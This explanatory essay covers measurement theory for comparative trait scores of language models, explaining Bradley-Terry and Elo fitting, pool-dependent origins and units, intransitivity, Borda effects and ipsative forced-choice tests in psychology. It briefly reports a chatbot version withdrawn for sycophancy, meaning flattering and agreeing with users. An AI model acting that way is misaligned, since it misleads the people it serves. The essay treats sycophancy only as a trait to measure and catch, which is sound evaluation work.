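# Why comparative trait scores for language models depend on the comparison pool

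## How comparisons produce a trait score

A trait score is a number meant to measure how strongly a language model shows a disposition such as warmth, candour or sycophancy (the habit of flattering and agreeing with people). Language models are the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train them for manner as well as accuracy, and the manner can go wrong. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a version of the model in ChatGPT because it was too sycophantic. To catch such a fault before release, or to check that retraining has fixed it, developers and others need a way to measure the trait.

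Researchers do not agree on what a trait is. In *Feedback Forensics*, a toolkit for measuring model personality, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) define a trait as any characteristic that distinguishes a model's responses from those of other models and that people would not normally call a capability. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) accept a profile as a description of a model only if it stays the same when the questions, framings or tasks change. If every chatbot flattered its users in nine replies out of ten, flattery would meet the second standard but not the first, because it would not distinguish one model from another. A user who complains that a chatbot flatters probably means that it does so across many prompts, whether or not other models do too.

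An absolute rating is a score given to one model's output on its own, either as a rate of behaviour or against a described scale. To measure how often a model flatters, for example, someone defines flattery, reads a sample of replies and counts the ones that fit. A comparative score is computed only from a judge's picks between pairs of replies, where the judge is the person or language model that decides which reply shows more of a trait. Suppose one model flatters in 6% of its replies and a rival in 3%, and a year later their successors flatter in 60% and 30%. The first model's successor still flatters more than the rival's, but both rates have grown tenfold.

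### From one verdict to a scale

Suppose a user pastes in a poem and asks whether it is ready to send to a magazine. Two models reply. Both suggest a change to the third line, but the first model begins by calling the poem stunning. A judge receives the prompt, both replies and an instruction to select the reply that compliments the user more. The judge can also declare a tie.

Findeis and colleagues ran comparisons of this kind on 500 English prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. They sent each prompt to successive Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models and paired every response with one from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged which of the two showed more of each trait, such as complimenting the user. Judges can favour the first or second reply because of its position, so the toolkit shuffles the order.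 *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025), a method for ranking models on values such as kindness, presents each pair to the judge in both orders and records a tie if the judge's two verdicts contradict each other.

The simplest way to summarize 500 verdicts is to count them. The "strength" score in *Feedback Forensics* multiplies agreement beyond chance by the share of pairs with a clear winner. When the order within each pair is shuffled, the product reduces to wins minus losses, divided by the number of pairs. A model that is more complimentary than GPT-4o on 240 prompts, less complimentary on 140 and tied on 120 would score (240 − 140) / 500 = 0.20, on a scale from −1 to 1. Real gaps can be much larger. Findeis and colleagues compared two April 2025 versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, one on Chatbot Arena and one released publicly. The Arena version scored 0.95 for enthusiastic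 tone, which means it sounded more enthusiastic than the public version in nearly every pair. The score doesn't measure how enthusiastic either version sounded on its own.

A tally works while everyone faces the same opponent. With thirty models and many different pairings, out-flattering a reserved model should count for less than out-flattering a shameless one. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that gives each competitor a strength and derives the chance of winning from the strengths. Ernst Zermelo published it for chess in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. If competitor A has strength a and competitor B has strength b, both positive numbers, then

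P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

With strengths of 3 and 1, A wins three comparisons in four. Strengths of 300 and 100 predict exactly the same, because only the ratio counts. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference:

ln(odds that A beats B) = ln a − ln b

"Strength" here means how much of the trait the judge sees in a model, so the strongest model in a sycophancy ranking is the one the judge finds most sycophantic. Strengths can't be observed directly, so a computer estimates them by finding the values that make the recorded verdicts most probable. A tie often counts as half a win for each side.

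Researchers then tend to print the strengths on the Elo scale, which Arpad Elo designed for chess players. Writing d for A's rating minus B's,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The 400 sets the unit: a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, as Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, explain for language models. A 200-point lead means odds of about 3.16 to 1 (the square root of 10), which is to say that A wins about 76% of comparisons. A lead of 100 points gives 64%. The conversion that Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, use for chatbot leaderboards is

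Elo = 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × ln a

or roughly 174 points for each unit of log-strength. The 1500 is only a convention. Adding a thousand points to every rating would leave every predicted win rate where it was, so the scale has no natural zero.

Unlike a tally, the formula can predict the result for two models that no judge has compared. In an invented example, judges pick model A as the bigger flatterer in 76% of its comparisons with B, and B in 64% of its comparisons with C. These rates correspond to leads of 200 and 100 points, so A should lead C by 300 points and be picked about 85% of the time. With the average set at 1500, the three ratings are roughly 1667, 1467 and 1367. The formula assumes that strengths lie along a single line. A judge who uses different criteria for different pairs may put A above B, B above C and C above A, and no three ratings can reproduce that cycle.

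Chess federations update ratings as results come in. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was a surprise. This method suits language models poorly because the ratings can depend on the order of the verdicts. Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 verdicts between two models and applied the update rule to them in different orders. When the models were nearly level, the order could decide which one finished ahead, and the ratings became stable only when averaged over a hundred or more reshuffles. Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players, whose strength changes between seasons, but a released model stays the same. The standard practice on leaderboards is to fit all the verdicts at once, which makes their order irrelevant.

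### What competes, and who judges

The competitors A and B can be models or something else, and the arithmetic is the same either way. Researchers use it in two designs to answer different questions.

One design ranks models on a single trait. For example, it might compare eight chatbots on kindness and rank them from most to least kind. *EigenBench* uses this design.

The other design ranks traits within one model. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) told a model to adopt one of two traits without revealing which. The traits came from a list of about 150, including "supportive" and "pedantic". A judge then guessed from the reply which trait the model had chosen, and the researchers converted 25,000 of these judgments into an Elo score for each trait. A high score for "supportive" means that this model chose it over other traits, so another model with a lower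 score might still be more supportive.

A score's comparison pool is everything the score is relative to, such as the other models in a ranking of models or the other traits in a ranking of traits. Both kinds of ranking also depend on the judges, which are sometimes part of the pool. In *EigenBench*, the models judge one another, and judges with higher scores get more weight, so adding a model changes both the set of models being compared and the set of judges.

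A model's score can depend heavily on the judge. Kargi and Salinas give an example from Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers against those of a fixed opponent. The reported win rate of Google's Gemini-2.5 is 79.0% with one judge and 49.1% with another, which moves it from second place to eighth. The stated margins of error, about 2 points for the first figure and 2.5 for the second, cover random variation in prompts and verdicts under one judge, but not the effect of changing the judge. Arena-Hard measures general quality, where judges have at least some facts to agree on, so there is no obvious reason to expect closer agreement about warmth.

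### Four words from human testing

Psychologists and teachers had to sort out the meaning of relative scores long before anyone scored a chatbot, and their vocabulary carries over.

A norm-referenced score shows where someone ranks among the others who were measured. Third place in a race is norm-referenced, since the same running time might have come tenth in a faster field. A criterion-referenced score compares performance or behaviour with a stated standard, regardless of who else was measured. In a driving test, for example, each learner passes or fails on their own driving.

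The remaining two words concern what a score can be set beside. Ask some friends to rank sport, music and reading, giving three points to the favourite, two to the next and one to the last. Everybody's points add up to six. That constant total is the mark of an ipsative score, one that is relative to the same respondent's other scores, as *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* defines it. The friend who ranks sport first may play once a month, and the friend who ranks it last may play every day and spend even longer on the piano and with books. To find out who is sportier, ask each of them for hours of sport per week. The answer is a normative score, one that allows different respondents to be compared on one trait. (Despite the resemblance, "normative" does not mean "norm-referenced". Hours of sport are comparable between friends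 even if nobody knows the average.)

Personality tests that make people choose between statements have traditionally produced ipsative scores. These scores can show that someone is more agreeable than conscientious, but not which of two people is more agreeable. *Study Protocol on Intentional Distortion in Personality Assessment* describes this limit and newer statistical models that try to overcome it. A person also cannot score high on every trait. *A Deep Learning-Based Latent Trait Model for Forced-Choice Personality Assessment* notes that if the statement a person picks as most like them scores one point and the one they pick as least like them scores minus one, the points in each block of statements add up to zero, and so do the points in the whole test.

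A ranking of models on one trait is norm-referenced, meaning that each model is scored relative to the other models. A ranking of traits within one model is ipsative, meaning that each trait is scored relative to the model's other traits. On the Elo scale, the average over all the traits is the same for every model, so one trait's score can rise only if others fall. If training made a model warmer and more candid to the same degree, comparing warmth with candour would not show the change. A count of flattering replies per hundred, using a fixed set of prompts and a fixed definition of flattery, is normative, meaning that it can be compared across models. It becomes criterion-referenced once someone states what rate is acceptable.

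### Why researchers compare anyway

Researchers can score answers to a mathematics benchmark as right or wrong, but they have no reference answer for how warm a reply to a grieving user should be, and a reply that seems kind to one person may seem fawning to another. Comparing replies lets researchers measure warmth without first defining how warm a reply must be to count as warm.

Picking the friendlier of two responses may also be simpler than giving each a friendliness score that stays consistent across hundreds of responses, as Findeis and colleagues point out. There is some support for this in people. *Development of a Forced-Choice Personality Inventory via Thurstonian Item Response Theory (TIRT)* describes comparing two statements as less demanding than rating each on a scale of seven or more options.

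When language models score on a number scale, they reuse a few numbers. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, had models assess political texts for qualities such as the negativity of campaign advertisements, which human coders had already compared. Asked for a score from 1 to 9, Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Having models choose between pairs of texts, and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the choices, produced better measurements than asking for scores directly. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) found the same weakness in two judges that assessed descriptions of simulated landings. The stronger judge ranked the descriptions better than the weaker one but scored them worse, because its scores clustered at 0 and 9 and left half of the pairs tied.

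Self-ratings are no better. When Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire written for people, five models gave the same number for every item, including items that contradict each other. Across all 56, a general tendency to answer towards one end of the scale accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% among human respondents. Forced choices remove the scale, but a model can also favour whichever option has a particular label, which is another reason to swap the order of the options.

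Much of this is an argument against badly used number scales, and only partly for comparing. Licht and colleagues kept the 1-to-9 scale and averaged all nine numbers, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, and got better results than with pairwise choices. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) traced the advantage of comparing to where the scores fell on the scale. Direct grading ordered the papers about as well, and the advantage disappeared once the analysis allowed for each method's own base rate. None of these studies measured a chatbot's character, but the clustering of scores on a few numbers comes from the judge, so it would presumably occur there too.

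Irrelevant features also affect comparisons much more than grades. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) added distractors to responses, which are features that a judge favors but that are unrelated to quality. The distractors flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences and only 9% of absolute scores. Seeing two replies side by side can lead the judge to choose based on any difference between them, so exclamation marks could easily decide a comparison of warmth.

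## What comparison scores can and cannot recover in theory

The comparison pool sets the zero point of a score, and it can also set the size of the unit and the weight of each opponent. The zero point and the unit affect the scores but not the order of the language models. Opponent weights can change which of two language models ranks higher if the Bradley-Terry model doesn't hold, meaning that one strength per language model can't reproduce every win rate. If it does hold, the effect of the weights disappears as the number of comparisons grows.

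### Where the scale starts

Write β for the logarithm of a model's strength, so that the log-odds that A beats B are βA − βB. Now add the same constant c to every model's β. The difference is then

(βA + c) − (βB + c) = βA − βB

Adding the same constant to every model's score leaves every win probability unchanged, because the constant cancels. A pool of models that rarely flatter and a pool of models that flatter heavily would therefore produce the same win probabilities if the gaps between their members were the same. Even with unlimited verdicts, a researcher could recover only the gaps between models, not how much the pool flatters overall.

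Suppose three models have log-strengths of 0, 1 and 2 in a sycophancy ranking. With about 174 Elo points per unit and the average set at 1500, their ratings are about 1326, 1500 and 1674. Each model beats the one below it in 73% of comparisons. If retraining then raises all three log-strengths by 1, to 1, 2 and 3, the win rates and ratings stay the same, even though the models are noticeably more sycophantic. If the old versions had stayed in the pool, each new version would beat its predecessor in 73% of comparisons.

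A model's score can also change when the model itself does not. If a new model of strength 3 replaces the weakest model in the earlier example, where the strengths were 0, 1 and 2, the pool's average strength rises from 1 to 2 and the former leader's sycophancy score falls from 1674 to 1500. Someone following only that model might conclude that its developer had made it less sycophantic, but its gap to the other remaining model is still 174 points.

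The data don't determine the origin, so whoever fits the scores has to choose one. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, describe the two usual rules. One makes the log-strengths add up to zero, which puts the origin at the pool's average. The other fixes a chosen competitor at zero and measures the others relative to it. The choice can be arbitrary. In *The Token Games* (2026), Henniger and Poesia had 18 language models set puzzles for one another, and fixed Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1000 because its name came first in the alphabet. GPT-5.4 scored 1746 and GPT-4o scored 135. If GPT-4o had been fixed at 1000 instead, GPT-5.4 would have scored 2611.

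The rule also affects the margins of error. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a margin of zero in that ranking because its rating is fixed at 1000, and the other seventeen models' margins include the uncertainty about its performance. Wu and colleagues show that a badly chosen reference can make every other score look more uncertain than necessary. They recommend centring the scores on their average, which minimizes their total variance. The margin of error on the difference between two models' scores is the same under either rule, so it is the better one to report.

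### Where the unit comes from

A gap of 100 points sounds like a fixed quantity of warmth, but its size depends on the judge. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. Thurstone supposed that each thing a person judges produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next. On a given occasion the person picks whichever impression is stronger. In its simplest form, the law is

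distance between A and B = x × (spread of the difference between impressions)

where x is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the share of verdicts for A. If A wins 84% of the time, x is about 1. The share is observable but the spread is not, so the usual practice is to call the spread 1. Distance is then a multiple of the judge's own inconsistency.

The Bradley-Terry model uses a slightly different curve, but Hamilton, Tawn and Firth note that the two models usually give very similar results in practice. Its unit also depends on how much the judge's impressions vary. Suppose A's replies are warmer than B's by an amount w, and the judge's impressions vary by an amount s. The fitted gap is then w/s. If one judge picks A in 64% of comparisons, A leads by 100 points. A judge who is half as inconsistent picks A in 76% and doubles the gap to 200 points, even though neither model's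 warmth has changed.

If the pool contains only models A and B, and a perfectly consistent judge prefers A in every comparison, no finite gap between their scores is large enough to fit the results. Wu and colleagues give the general condition for finite scores: however one divides the pool into two groups, each group must contain a model that has beaten a model in the other at least once. The two Llama 4 Maverick versions that Findeis and colleagues compared for enthusiasm came close to violating this condition. Kargi and Salinas add a small penalty for large strengths, which keeps the gap finite but makes its size depend partly on the penalty.

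Kargi and Salinas's results show how much the unit can vary. They used eight language models to judge answers from 55 chatbots and compared the resulting ratings with ratings from human votes. The judges ranked the chatbots in mostly the same order as the human votes, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98. But the average error in the ratings ranged from 27.5 to 63.4 Elo points, depending on the judge. Strong models were rated too high and weak ones too low, as they would be on a stretched scale. Kargi and Salinas attribute this to recording only which answer won, which makes a narrow preference count as much as a decisive one. When they converted each judge's margin into a probability of winning, the average error fell to 17.9 points. These judges assessed general quality, whereas for a trait, a large set of human votes is seldom available to check the scale.

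Some scores use a unit that depends on the pool. A z-score divides a model's distance from the pool's average by the standard deviation of the pool's scores. In the pool of 0, 1 and 2, the models at 1 and 2 are 1.22 standard deviations apart. If the model at 0 is replaced with an extremely sycophantic one at 6, the same two models are only 0.46 standard deviations apart, although their Elo gap is still 174 points. Percentiles, which give the share of the pool that a model outscores, also change with the pool. Adding ten models that rank between two existing ones widens the percentile gap between those two, while adding ten that rank above both narrows it.

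### What stays the same in every pool

If the Bradley-Terry model is true, the gap between A and B is the same in any pool, apart from sampling error, because it depends on βA and βB, which do not change when another model is added. Wu and colleagues prove that the fitted scores converge on the true ones as more judges take part, provided that finite scores exist. The proof does not require every pair to be compared equally often. Under these conditions, a reader can compare two models' gap on one leaderboard with their gap on another, as long as both leaderboards use the same kind of judge and prompts.

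The Danish statistician Georg Rasch made this a requirement for measurement in general and called it specific objectivity. *Objectivity* explains that two people should differ by the same number of units whichever sample of test items they answer. *Dichotomous Rasch Model derived from Specific Objectivity* reproduces a 1977 definition, under which the result of comparing two objects must not depend on anything else within the frame of reference. The requirement is called "specific" because it applies only within that frame. For a trait ranking, the frame would include the judge, the instruction and the kind of prompt. If the Bradley-Terry model is true, the gap between two language models' scores stays the same when their rivals change, but it may change when the judge does.

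The condition is demanding. It requires odds to multiply, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth show:

odds(A beats C) = odds(A beats B) × odds(B beats C)

If A is a 2 to 1 favourite over B and B is a 3 to 1 favourite over C, then A must be a 6 to 1 favourite over C. The log-odds add, so every chain of comparisons between two models gives the same log-odds gap.

Real verdicts may not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Thirty models have 435 pairs, each with its own win rate, and the formula has to reproduce them all from 29 independent score gaps. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this small number of gaps as the source of both the formula's convenience and its limits. The fit can be poor even for games with clear winners. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites a 2018 finding that the formula poorly fits matches among about 200 chess programs.

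### How a third model can reverse the order of two others

Suppose that a judge picks the warmer reply, with these results:

- A beats B in 55% of comparisons.
- A beats C in 60%.
- B beats C in 90%.

If A beats B in 55% of comparisons, A leads by about 35 points in a pool of just the two, 1517 to 1483. C then joins the pool, losing to A in 60% of comparisons and to B in 90%. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, A's average win rate is (0.55 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.575, and B's is (0.45 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.675. The fitted ratings are now about 1539 for A, 1589 for B and 1372 for C. A's rating has risen, but A now ranks below B, even though it still beats B in 55% of comparisons.

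This happens because the odds do not multiply. A's odds against B are 1.22 to 1 and B's against C are 9 to 1, so if they multiplied, A would beat C at 11 to 1, or about 92% of the time, but A wins only 60%. No three strengths can reproduce all three win rates, so the fitted strengths are a compromise, implying that B beats A 57% of the time.

The compromise depends on how often each pair is compared. The table uses the same three win rates throughout, with enough comparisons to eliminate sampling error.

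| Comparisons the judge makes | A's lead over B, in Elo points |
|---|---|
| A–B only | 35 |
| A–B and B–C equally often, never A–C | 35 |
| A–B three times as often as A–C or B–C | 0 |
| All three pairs equally often | −51 |
| A–C and B–C equally often, never A–B | −311 |

In the last row, A and B are each compared only with C. B does far better against C, so it leads A by 311 points, even though it loses to A when the two are compared directly.

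*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that whenever log-odds fail to add up, at least two schedules of comparisons lead to different final ratings. The proof builds these schedules from chains like those in the table, where only one route connects any two models. Two routes between the same pair give different total log-odds, so the two schedules give that pair different rating gaps. Every mixture of the schedules also has its own definite final ratings, so ratings can converge and still depend on which models were compared with each other.

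More data doesn't fix the errors that arise when the Bradley-Terry model is false. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that fitting the model then finds the closest approximation, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The paper tests this on two artificial sets of comparisons, one that follows the model and one that violates it in a way that leaves the best-fitting scores unchanged. With 131,072 comparisons, the scores were close to their targets in both sets, but the predicted win rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the set that follows the model and 6.6 in the one that doesn't. Narrow margins of error on a leaderboard therefore don't show that the Bradley-Terry model fits the data.

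The preferences in the A, B and C example are transitive, because A beats both rivals and B beats C. Intransitivity usually means a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, though Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan use the term more broadly for any failure of log-odds to add up. A cycle guarantees that the Bradley-Terry model is false, but the model can be false without one. Experiments can show whether judges of a trait produce cycles, but finding none would not guarantee a reliable ranking.

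Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, study a family of such cases. One player beats both others with probability g, and the second beats the third with probability d. The second player gets the highest Elo score when g is close to a half and d is close to 1. If every pair plays equally often, comparing average win rates shows that the second player overtakes the first exactly when d is greater than 3g − 1. If g is 0.55, for example, any d above 0.65 is enough. In this arrangement, a model that beats each rival at least two times in three cannot be overtaken.

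Replacing the Bradley-Terry curve with Thurstone's would not help, because the problem comes from giving each model a single number. Any formula of this type implies what Fang and colleagues call strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In the example, A would have to beat C at least 90% of the time, but it does so only 60% of the time.

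### The Borda count and irrelevant alternatives

Average win rate is a version of the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate gets more points for each higher place. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define this version as the average probability that an option beats the others. They prove that if every pair is equally likely to be compared, a fitted Bradley-Terry model puts the options in the same order as their Borda counts, which is why average win rates predicted the order in the example.

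At the best fit, the number of wins the formula predicts for each model equals the number it actually won. When every pair meets equally often, every model faces the same opponents, so a model with a higher score has more predicted wins. Ranking the models by score therefore gives the same order as counting their wins, and the formula adds only the distances between scores.

Rankings from the Bradley-Terry model and from plain win rates can differ when comparison schedules are uneven. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) measured the rank correlation between the two. It was 0.98 in a controlled set of 11 language models, each with between 501 and 529 comparisons, and 0.91 in data from Chatbot Arena, where models had between 954 and 30,416. Some of that difference is expected, because Bradley-Terry corrects for the strength of each model's opponents. The correlations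 don't measure how much of the correction was right.

The Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the order of A and B to depend only on how they compare with each other. A third candidate can change their order by taking more points from one than from the other. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) explains how someone could exploit this by nominating an extra candidate.

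If 55 of 100 voters prefer B to A, B wins a two-way election. If C, a slightly worse copy of A, also runs, the 45 voters who prefer A rank the candidates A, C, B, and the other 55 rank them B, A, C. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, A gets 245 points, B gets 210 and C gets 145. A wins, although 55 voters still prefer B to A. In principle, a developer could raise its model in a kindness ranking in the same way, by releasing a slightly less kind version of it.

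The same phrase has another meaning in the theory of choice, which can make the Bradley-Terry model look safer than it is. Under Luce's choice axiom, as Fang and colleagues describe it, the relative chance of choosing one option over another does not change when other options are present. The Bradley-Terry model is the two-option case. The axiom is an assumption about how people choose, and fitting the model does not make it true. Even if a judge sees only A and B, and C cannot influence those verdicts, C can still change the order of A and B when the model is fitted to all the verdicts together.

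Both orders in the A, B and C example can be reasonable, depending on what the reader needs to know. For someone choosing between A and B for a counselling service, the relevant evidence is their direct comparisons, which favour A. B is the better choice for someone who wants a model that is usually warmer than its rivals, at least among these three. "The warmest model" could therefore mean either A or B, and a single leaderboard ranking cannot show both orders.

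### Traits with more than one aspect

A trait like warmth, which has several aspects, could easily produce the odd win rates in the example. A reply can be warm because its words are gentle and sympathetic, or because it offers practical help, such as drafting a difficult letter. Models that are good at one may not be good at the other, and a judge told to pick "the warmer reply" may attend to different aspects on different prompts.

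Suppose that there are 100 prompts. On 55 of them the judge goes by tone, and on the other 45 by deed. A has the warmest tone and B does the most to help:

- On the tone prompts, A always comes first. B sounds warmer than C on 45 of them, and C sounds warmer than B on 10.
- On the deed prompts, B always comes first. C does more than A on 40 of them, and A does more than C on 5.

A therefore beats B on 55 prompts and C on 55 + 5 = 60, and B beats C on 45 + 45 = 90. These counts match the win rates in the example. The judge is perfectly consistent within each aspect, and no prompt involves a cycle.

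C lowers A's average because it often beats A at practical help, where A is weak. A model D with the opposite profile would raise it. Suppose D sounds warmer than B but gives less practical help than A. It would lose to A on all 100 prompts and beat B on the 55 tone prompts. In a pool of A, B and D, A's average win rate would be 0.775 and B's would be 0.45. The choice of rivals therefore in effect decides whether tone or help matters more to warmth, even though nobody has made that decision explicitly.

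Siththaranjan and colleagues call the judge's unrecorded criterion "hidden context", a term that covers anything that affects a verdict but is missing from the data, such as which person gave it. They show that a model's Borda count is its average percentile within the pool across criteria, with each criterion weighted by how often it applies. The score therefore depends on which models are in the pool. Because percentiles depend only on rank, a model that does far more for the user than any rival gains no more from a deed prompt than one that does slightly more.

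Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the effects of hidden context are random, independent and distributed in the same way for every option, then under mild conditions the fitted order matches the order of the true averages. That condition fails when some models specialize in tone and others in help, because a change of criterion then favors some models and hurts others. They also prove that, in general, no fixed method can always recover even the order of the averages from comparisons alone, however many it has. A researcher who wants to know which model is warmest on average, with stated weights for tone and help, needs information beyond the comparisons.

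They also tested whether mixed criteria can be detected in the data. They used a public set of comparisons between chatbot replies, in which some people had chosen the more helpful and honest reply and others the more harmless one. Their method estimates a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. It then calculates what share of the variation in scores comes from the replies themselves, and attributes the rest to hidden context. In one version of the method, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons. It fell to 0.53 when the researchers combined the two sets without labels. The method works without a record of which criterion each person used, so it might also help detect when judges are reading "warmth" in more than one way. If they are, asking about tone and help separately would at least keep the choice of rivals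 from determining how much each one counts.

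## Studies of human forced-choice tests

Comparing language models with each other can't show how much of a trait the whole pool has. Similarly, ipsative scores, which compare a person's traits with each other, can't show whether the person is high or low on all of them. Raymond Cattell coined the term "ipsative" in 1944, and psychologists have argued for decades about whether employers and researchers can use such scores to compare people.

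### Why make people choose

Most personality questionnaires present one statement at a time and ask how strongly the person agrees. Some people avoid the ends of the answer scale, others favour them, and some agree with nearly everything, including statements that contradict each other. A manager who admires one quality in an employee may rate the employee higher on everything else, which psychologists call a halo effect. A job applicant can claim every good quality on the list.

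A forced-choice test groups statements into blocks and asks people to rank them or pick one. For example, a block might contain three statements from *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2011): "I manage to relax easily" (indicating calmness), "I am careful over detail" (conscientiousness), and "I enjoy working with others" (sociability). Respondents can put only one statement first, so they can't simply agree with everything.

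The forced-choice format discourages faking only if the statements in each group look equally desirable. Otherwise an applicant can pick the best-looking one. Test developers therefore ask people to rate how desirable each statement sounds and group statements with similar ratings. Statements that are equally desirable for one job may not be for another. Bürkner, Schulte and Holling (2019), in *On the Statistical and Practical Limitations of Thurstonian IRT Models*, point out that "I am very talkative" might be more desirable in a salesperson than in an auditor.

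There is decent evidence that forced choice improves assessments. *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2012) cites a 2007 study by Bartram in which managers assessed their staff, a setting with strong halo effects. Making the managers choose between behaviours raised the correlations between their assessments and related personal attributes by as much as 50%. *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* (Schulte, Holling and Bürkner) cites a 2019 meta-analysis in which forced choice greatly reduced faking. Psychologists therefore had good reason to keep the format and look for a better way to score it.

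### Classical scoring and the missing level

The classical method scores each statement by its rank within its block. In a block of three, the top statement adds 2 points to its trait, the middle one adds 1 and the bottom one adds 0.

Suppose that Ana's true levels of conscientiousness, sociability and calmness are 9, 8 and 7 on a ten-point scale, and Ben's are 3, 2 and 1. They take a test of 20 blocks, each with one statement for each trait. The statements are equally good indicators, and each person ranks them by their own true trait levels. Ana and Ben both put the conscientious statement first, the sociable one second and the calm one last in every block. If a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none, both score 40 for conscientiousness, 20 for sociability and 0 for calmness.

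Real people answer less consistently, but that doesn't help distinguish Ana from Ben. If the chance of preferring one statement to another depends only on the gap between two trait levels, Ana and Ben have the same chances in every block because their gaps are the same. A longer test would measure those gaps more precisely but still give no information about how high their traits are overall.

### What follows from a constant total

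Every respondent's scores on the k traits add up to the same number C:

X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₖ = C

A number that is the same for everyone has no variance. The variance of a sum equals the variances of its parts plus all the covariances between them, so if each trait score has variance σ² and the average correlation is r,

kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ² = 0, which gives r = −1/(k − 1)

With three traits, the average correlation between trait scores has to be −0.5, even if people who are high on one trait are actually usually high on the other two. The distortion shrinks as the number of traits grows. The average correlation is about −0.03 with 30 traits and −0.007 with 144, which is roughly the number that Maiya and colleagues gave their language model to choose from.

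The loss of level doesn't shrink in the same way. If Ana were six points above Ben on each of 144 traits, the two would still get identical scores. How much this matters depends on whether the traits tend to go together. Suppose that a test measures without error and records each trait as a distance from the person's own average. If every two traits have a true correlation of ρ, the correlation between people's scores on a trait and their true levels is

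√((1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k)

The expression under the root is the share of the variance that remains after subtracting each person's average.

| Number of traits | Average correlation between scores | Score against true level, unrelated traits | Score against true level, traits correlating 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.50 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 5 | −0.25 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 12 | −0.09 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 30 | −0.03 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
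| 144 | −0.007 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

If the traits are unrelated, a person who is high on some will be low on others, and across enough traits most people have about the same average. Forced-choice scores then lose little by ignoring that average. If the traits correlate at 0.3, people's averages differ however many traits the test covers, and the scores' correlation with true trait levels cannot exceed √0.7, or about 0.84.

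A constant total also distorts correlations with anything outside the test. For an outside measure Y, such as job performance,

Cov(X₁, Y) + … + Cov(Xₖ, Y) = Cov(C, Y) = 0

because a constant can't covary with anything. Suppose that the true covariances of conscientiousness, sociability and calmness with job performance are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Measured from each person's own average, they become 0.1, 0 and −0.1. An employer might conclude that calm people do worse at the job, when they do better.

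### The dispute over comparing people

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares credit the algebra of the covariances to a 1966 work by Clemans, who also showed that any one score can be calculated from the others. This redundancy rules out some standard methods, such as maximum likelihood factor analysis.

In 1970 Hicks pointed out that a group of scientists may have a low average score for aesthetic interest simply because their theoretical interest is very high, even if they care about art as much as other people do, or more. In 1988 Johnson, Wood and Blinkhorn criticized the use of ipsative personality tests in "Spuriouser and spuriouser", arguing that the constraint creates spurious negative relationships with outside measures and that the tests' published reliabilities were too high.

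The defenders replied that these problems hardly matter on a test with many traits. Saville and Willson simulated such tests in 1991. According to Schulte and colleagues, classical scores in the simulations had a reliability (the squared correlation between estimated and true scores, where 1 is perfect) of 0.92 with 32 traits and 0.79 with seven unrelated ones. Saville and Willson also reported that the forced-choice and rating versions of a real 30-trait questionnaire predicted outside measures about equally well. Saville had a stake in the answer because he co-authored the Occupational Personality Questionnaire, a commercial forced-choice test with 30 or 32 traits depending on the version.

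Baron argued in 1996 that when a test has many fairly independent scales, few people score high on nearly all of them or low on nearly all of them. Only those people get badly distorted profiles. Bartram tested this the same year by simulating ordinary scores and subtracting each person's average. The resulting scores correlated with the originals at 0.96 for 12 unrelated traits and 0.98 for 30. When the traits correlated at 0.3, the figures were 0.81 and 0.82. These results are almost exactly what the formula in the previous section predicts, and they show that increasing the number of traits from 12 to 30 helps very little if the traits are correlated.

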